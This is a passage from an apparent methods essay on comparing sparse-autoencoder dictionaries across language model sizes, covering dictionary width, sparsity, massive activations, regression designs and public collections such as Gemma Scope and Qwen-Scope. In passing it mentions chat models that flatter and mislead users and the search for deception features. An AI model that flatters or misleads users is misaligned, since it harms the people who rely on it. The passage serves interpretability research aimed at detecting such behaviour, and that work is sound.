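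Three model sizes, four widths and three runs make 36 autoencoders for one layer of each model. All the autoencoders for the same layer of the same model can train on the same stored activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8 billion tokens of activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Storage therefore limits the number of models and layers more than the number of widths.

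### Equal width or equal expansion factor

The simplest way to remove the effect of dictionary size is to give both models the same number of features. This may put the large model at a disadvantage, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same error. If the large model draws finer distinctions among common concepts, its dictionary may use more features for those distinctions and have fewer left for rare concepts. The analyst would then see little difference between the models even though they differ.

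This disadvantage only counts against the large model, so if the large model still covers more concepts at equal width, that is good evidence for an effect of model size. A tie is inconclusive because the disadvantage could be hiding such an effect.

An equal expansion factor gives the large model more features in proportion to its activation width, so model size and dictionary size are confounded again. In *Qwen-Scope*, where the factor is 16 for all the dense models, the largest model's dictionary has 2.5 times as many features as the smallest's. The smaller dictionary has a 50 per cent chance of covering a concept at its frequency threshold. If the odds of coverage rise in proportion to the number of alive features, the larger dictionary has a 71 per cent chance of covering the same concept. This gap of 21 points would appear even if both models represented the concept equally well.

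Activation width is a poor guide to how many features a model needs. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, both have a width of 2,048, so a fixed expansion factor would give them dictionaries of the same size.

With dictionaries of several sizes for each model, the analyst can compare the models both at equal dictionary size and at equal expansion factor. Gemma 2's models with 2 and 9 billion parameters have activation widths of 2,304 and 3,584, so a dictionary of 131,072 features has an expansion factor of 57 on the smaller model and 37 on the larger. To match the factor of 57, the larger model would need about 204,000 features, and the analyst can estimate its coverage at that size from its next smaller and next larger dictionaries. If the larger model has better coverage at equal expansion factor but not at equal dictionary size, it remains unclear whether model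 size or dictionary size explains the difference.

Matching dictionaries by their number of alive features is better than matching them by nominal width, because dead features cover nothing. But the number of alive features depends partly on the model. If a small model has too little structure to keep a million features in use, correcting for dead features removes part of the difference under study. Analysts should therefore report coverage against both counts. The two give nearly the same result when almost no features are dead.

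### Equal sparsity or equal error

An equal L0 prevents one dictionary from using more features per token than the other, but it may be too strict for a large model that combines more concepts on a token. The best precaution is to train each combination of model size and dictionary size at two or three values of L0 and see whether the conclusion changes.

Matching dictionaries on reconstruction error makes them equally faithful to their models, but the large model usually needs a much wider dictionary to reach the same error, so the analyst again compares different widths. Dictionaries with similar error can also differ in how well they preserve the model's ability to predict text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, doubled the L0 of their dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B from 80 to 160. The variance explained barely changed,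 although the model generally predicted text better when it ran on the reconstructions.

Very large activations distort the error further. Many language models produce a few enormous values on particular tokens, often the first in a passage, and these can make most of the variance lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what follows for the usual score. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along that direction, the total error is

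$$E = w\,E_1 + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

where $E_1$ is the share of the variance along the direction that the autoencoder fails to explain, and $E_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $E_1$ is close to zero and

$$E_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{E}{1-w}$$

The next table gives the results of this formula for the shares that Delisle and Tan measured in the middle layers of five models, assuming a reported error of 1 per cent for each.

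| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Error on the rest, if the reported error is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 4.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.4% | 15% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 28% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7% | 23% |

Matching the two smaller Pythia models at 1 per cent would leave nearly twice as much of the remaining variance unexplained in the larger one, which might then seem to have fewer concepts. In the worst case Delisle and Tan report, autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B missed 33 per cent of the remaining variance even though they explained 99.96 per cent of the total.

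Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on what remains, and then add the direction back. For dictionaries that already exist, the analyst can at least exclude that direction when calculating the error. Leaving out the first token is not always enough. Doing so reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share in Qwen 2.5 7B stayed at 99.7 per cent.

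The dominant direction also interferes with L0 and with the choice of features. On tokens with very large activations, ordinary autoencoders for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features to represent it, leaving almost none for content. Different training runs also represented it with different features, and removing one of these greatly harmed predictions. As a result, 47 of the 50 most important GPT-2 features had no match in a second run. Features for a comparison of models should therefore not be chosen by how much removing them harms predictions.

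### Text, depth and chat training

All the autoencoders should train on the same text, and that text should contain the concepts on the list. Training every dictionary on the same number of tokens may leave the widest ones undertrained, while giving wider dictionaries more tokens mixes the effect of width with the effect of training. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest dictionaries, 16 billion for their widest and 8 billion for the rest. This schedule does little harm to a comparison between models at the same width if it is the same for every model. But in a comparison between widths, the widest dictionaries have also trained on four times as many tokens as the narrowest. If dictionaries for large models need longer to converge, even an identical schedule favours the small model. Training one dictionary per model for twice as long would check for this.

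The comparison should match layers by relative depth, because the twelfth layer can be halfway through one model and near the start of another. A concept may still be clearest at half depth in a small model and at two-thirds depth in a large one, so at a single depth it would look missing from one of them. Testing the same three or four relative depths in every model and reporting each concept's best coverage largely solves this problem. Taking the best result from several dictionaries also gives more chances for accidental matches, so the random baseline should use the best result across the same depths.

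Base models (those without chat training) give the cleanest test of model size, because developers may train the chat versions of their small and large models differently. But base models can't show what chat training adds, and chat models are the ones that flatter and mislead users. If resources allow, the analyst should run the whole design on both. If the analyst added a chat model only at the largest size, the effects of chat training would be hard to separate from those of model size.

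### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An analyst uses dictionaries of three widths on two models and counts how many of 100 concepts each dictionary covers.

| | 16K features | 131K features | 1M features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 45 | 62 |
| Large model | 22 | 52 | 74 |
| Difference | 2 | 7 | 12 |

If a study compared only the small model with the narrowest dictionary and the large model with the widest, coverage would be 20 and 74 per cent. Those two results could not show how much of the 54-point gap comes from the model, because the dictionary size also differs.

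The gain attributed to each size depends on which one the analyst changes first. If the analyst first widens the small model's dictionary, coverage rises by 42 points, from 20 to 62, and switching to the large model then adds 12, bringing it to 74. If the analyst switches models first, coverage rises by 2 points, from 20 to 22, and widening the large model's dictionary then adds 52. Model size therefore accounts for either 12 points or 2, even though the data are the same.

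The two answers differ because the effect of one size depends on the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is

$$74 - 62 - 22 + 20 = 10$$

Of the 54-point gap, 42 points come from widening the small model's dictionary, 2 from changing the model at the narrowest width, and 10 appear only when both sizes increase. Averaging over the two orders would give 47 points to the dictionary and 7 to the model, but would hide that changing the model makes a larger difference when the dictionary is wider. Reporting the difference between the models at each width is more useful.

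We would expect this kind of interaction if large models differ from small ones mainly in rare concepts that only a wide dictionary has room for. But dead features could produce the same figures. If the small model's widest dictionary had 300,000 alive features and the large model's had 900,000, the dictionaries would differ in effective size despite their equal nominal width.

The totals also don't show how many concepts have features in both models. A lead of 74 to 62 could mean that 60 concepts have features in both models, 14 only in the large one and 2 only in the small one. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 240 comparisons. The same totals could also come from 48 shared concepts, 26 found only in the large model and 14 only in the small one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 12 comparisons, so it is much weaker evidence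 of a difference between the models. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each concept as well as the totals.

One hundred concepts are also too few to measure the interaction well. If the four percentages came from independent samples, the standard error of the 10-point interaction would be about 9 points. Using the same concepts for all four probably reduces the error, but a list of several hundred would be safer.

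### A regression over all the combinations

A table of percentages treats all concepts alike, although a common concept should appear in almost any dictionary and a very rare one in none. A logistic regression can take this into account. Let $P$ be the probability that a dictionary covers a concept, $f$ the concept's frequency per token, $A$ the number of alive features, and $M$ the size of the model on a logarithmic scale, with zero for the smallest. The regression is

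$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(fA) + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 M \ln(fA)$$

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the product $fA$ determined coverage, and the chance of a feature reached 50 per cent when $fA$ was slightly below 1. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how steeply coverage rises with $fA$. If model size has no effect beyond that of the dictionary, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are zero and the curves for all the models coincide. A positive $\beta_2$ means that a larger model has better coverage when $fA$ equals 1, and a positive $\beta_3$ means that its advantage grows as $fA$ rises.

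In an invented example, the coefficients are $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0.5$ and $\beta_3 = 0.2$, and $M$ is 0 for a small model and 1 for a large one.

| $fA$ | Small model | Large model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 96.3% | 5.4 |

The difference in percentage points shrinks in the last row because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the large model's advantage keeps growing on the scale of the regression. The coefficients also imply that when $fA$ is 1, the small model would need $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as many alive features to match the large model's coverage.

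The product $fA$ treats a common concept in a narrow dictionary like a rare concept in a wide one, but if small models lack mainly rare concepts, the large model should have an advantage only in the second case. Adding the terms $\ln f$ and $M \ln f$ tests this. A negative coefficient on $M \ln f$ would mean that, for the same $fA$, the large model's advantage is greater for rarer concepts.

Every concept appears in every combination, so the results for one concept are not independent, and the regression should give each concept its own intercept. This also helps with abstract concepts, whose frequency $f$ is hard to measure. Since $\ln(fA) = \ln f + \ln A$, the intercept can absorb the part that depends on $f$, and the analyst only has to measure $A$, the number of alive features. However, the analyst can then no longer test whether the large model's advantage depends on rarity.

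A large number of rows can make the estimate of $\beta_2$ look more certain than it is. Five models, four widths, three runs and 500 concepts give 30,000 rows, but a peculiarity in the training of just one model could produce a positive $\beta_2$. The uncertainty in that coefficient should therefore reflect the number of models, for instance by showing how much it changes when the analyst leaves out each model in turn. With only two models, the regression can describe the difference between them but cannot show that model size caused it.

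### What the public dictionaries allow

Nobody has to train all these autoencoders from scratch, because several public collections already cover part of the design.

Lieberum and colleagues provide dictionaries of the same seven widths, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The numbering starts at zero, so both layers are exactly halfway through their models. The 27-billion-parameter model also has a dictionary at its halfway point, but only with 131,072 features, so it adds a third model at that width alone. They trained several dictionaries of different sparsity for each combination, so the analyst has to pick those with the closest L0. The main weakness is the narrow range of model sizes, since the 9B model is less than four times as large as the 2B.

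The collection by McDougall and colleagues comes closest to a ready-made crossed design. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, the largest with 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. For each size, it has residual-stream dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features at four matched depths, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. With depth and target L0 held fixed, the five model sizes and four dictionary sizes form a grid of 20 dictionaries.

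The release has repeat runs for only one combination of width and L0, so the analyst would have to assume that other widths vary as much between runs. It also includes dictionaries for the chat models, which started from the base models' dictionaries and continued training on chat responses. This makes it easy to trace a feature between the base and chat versions, but may favour features the base model already had.

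*Qwen-Scope* is less suitable because its dictionary width changes with the model. Its most useful comparison is between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have an activation width of 2,048 and a dictionary of about 32,000 features with an L0 of 50, so they match in both dictionary width and expansion factor. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It has about 18 times as many parameters as the smaller model, but it uses only about 3 billion of them on each token, less than twice as many as the smaller model uses. A difference between the two could come from the number of parameters, the architecture, or the number of layers, which is 48 in the larger model and 28 in the smaller.

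The larger model also has a dictionary four times as wide, but that dictionary has an L0 of 100 instead of 50. Comparing the two dictionaries would therefore mix the effects of width and sparsity. Qwen3-1.7B has dictionaries with both L0 values at the same width, so the analyst could measure the effect of L0 there and assume it is similar in the larger model. The newer Qwen3.5 family contains a second similar pair of models, with 2 and 35 billion parameters.

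Two other pairs in the collection could serve as a control. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B have the same activation width, dictionary width and L0 values, as do Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models in each pair are nearly the same size but belong to different generations. If coverage differs by 10 points within such a pair, the same difference between a small and a large model is weak evidence that size affects coverage.

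| Collection | Subject models | Dictionary widths | L0 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 27B at one width | Seven, 16,384 to 1,048,576 | Several per width | Narrow range of model sizes |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Four, about 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 | Repeat runs for one combination only |
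| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Mostly 16 times the activation width | 50 and 100 | Width follows the model |

He and colleagues describe dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and for the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. But they trained the autoencoders on educational web pages, not conversations, so the dictionaries may lack features for misleading a user.

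Published error scores can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan recalculated them without the dominant direction. The error hardly changed in most of the older public dictionaries, including those for Gemma 2, but it was typically about twice the reported figure in those for Gemma 3. For *Qwen-Scope* it was almost 100 times the reported figure until they removed the tokens with extreme activations, as the Qwen team had done in training. The team does not give its cutoff, and such tokens were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so the filter may have changed the training data more for the smaller model in the matched pair than for the larger one.

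### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. Dictionary width and L0 are then the same for every model by construction, and the analyst no longer has to match features between dictionaries.

A crosscoder joins the activations of two models on the same text into one vector. Each feature has one activation shared by both models and a separate decoder vector for each. If a feature's decoder vector is long for the large model and close to zero for the small one, the feature appears to belong only to the large model. The crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues released join several layers of one model instead, so they don't help compare model sizes.

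Ognev and colleagues gave each model its own encoder and decoder around a shared set of features. During training, the method selects the active features by combining scores from all the models. Half of the time, it uses only one model's scores instead, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. It scales each model's scores to the same total so that the model with the largest activations doesn't always determine the selection. It also trains each model's feature activations to reconstruct the other models' activations.

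The shared dictionary was trained on four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. It explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average when features were selected separately for each model, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate autoencoders. A crosscoder explained only 57.4 per cent on average. It did tolerably on three of the models but explained just 23 per cent for Gemma 3. If Gemma had been the large model in a comparison of sizes, the crosscoder's dictionary would have missed most of what set it apart.

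To measure how widely the models share a feature, Ognev and colleagues count how often each model selects it. If model $m$ accounts for a share $q_m$ of all these selections, the effective number of models that use the feature is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_m q_m^2}$$

With two models, the score is 2 if both select the feature equally often and 1 if only one ever selects it. A deception feature that the large model selected on 900 tokens and the small model on 100 would score 1.22. A collection of such features would be direct evidence that the large model uses concepts the small one mostly lacks.

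Shared dictionaries are biased against finding such features. A feature shared by both models counts once toward the limit on active features, while two separate features count twice, so training favours sharing. A concept like betrayal in the small model and a finer one like biding one's time in the large model could end up as one feature. Ognev and colleagues add to this pressure by making each model's activations reconstruct the others', and they acknowledge that training partly imposes the agreement they measure. Models may also use a shared feature differently. Scores for how a feature affects the output correlated at only 0.48 between models.

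The method doesn't solve the counting problem either, since Ognev and colleagues found two separate features for the word "United". They also haven't tested it on models of different sizes. The dominant direction also affects crosscoders, making their features less likely to recur between runs. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on Pythia 1.4B, only 3 to 4 per cent of a crosscoder's 50 most important features recurred in another run. After they removed the dominant direction from both inputs, 83 to 93 per cent recurred.

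An analyst can also add a new model to a shared dictionary while keeping the dictionary fixed. Ognev and colleagues trained only the new model's encoder and decoder, which on average explained about 98 per cent as much variance as the model's own autoencoder. An analyst could build a dictionary on large models, attach a small model, and see which deception features fire on the right passages. But the new encoder learns to reproduce the original models' feature selections, so it works like a large set of trained probes. It might find a concept that an ordinary dictionary for the small model would never separate from others. A dictionary built on large models also lacks features for concepts that only the small model has, so the analyst should repeat the test with a dictionary built on small models and a large model attached.

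### Questions to ask of a published claim

Someone reading that larger models have richer value features can check the claim with a few questions:

- Did the researchers examine the small model with a dictionary as wide as the large model's?
- How many features were alive in each dictionary, and did a fixed expansion factor make one larger than the other?
- Does "richer" refer to a number of features or to coverage of a list, and did the researchers write the list before they looked?
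- Did L0, training text, relative depth and chat training match?
- If the researchers matched reconstruction error, did they check for a dominant direction?
- Did both models get the same search, the same number of candidates and blind labels?
- Is the difference larger than the differences between repeat runs, and larger than in a random baseline?
- How many model sizes did the study include, and did they come from one family?
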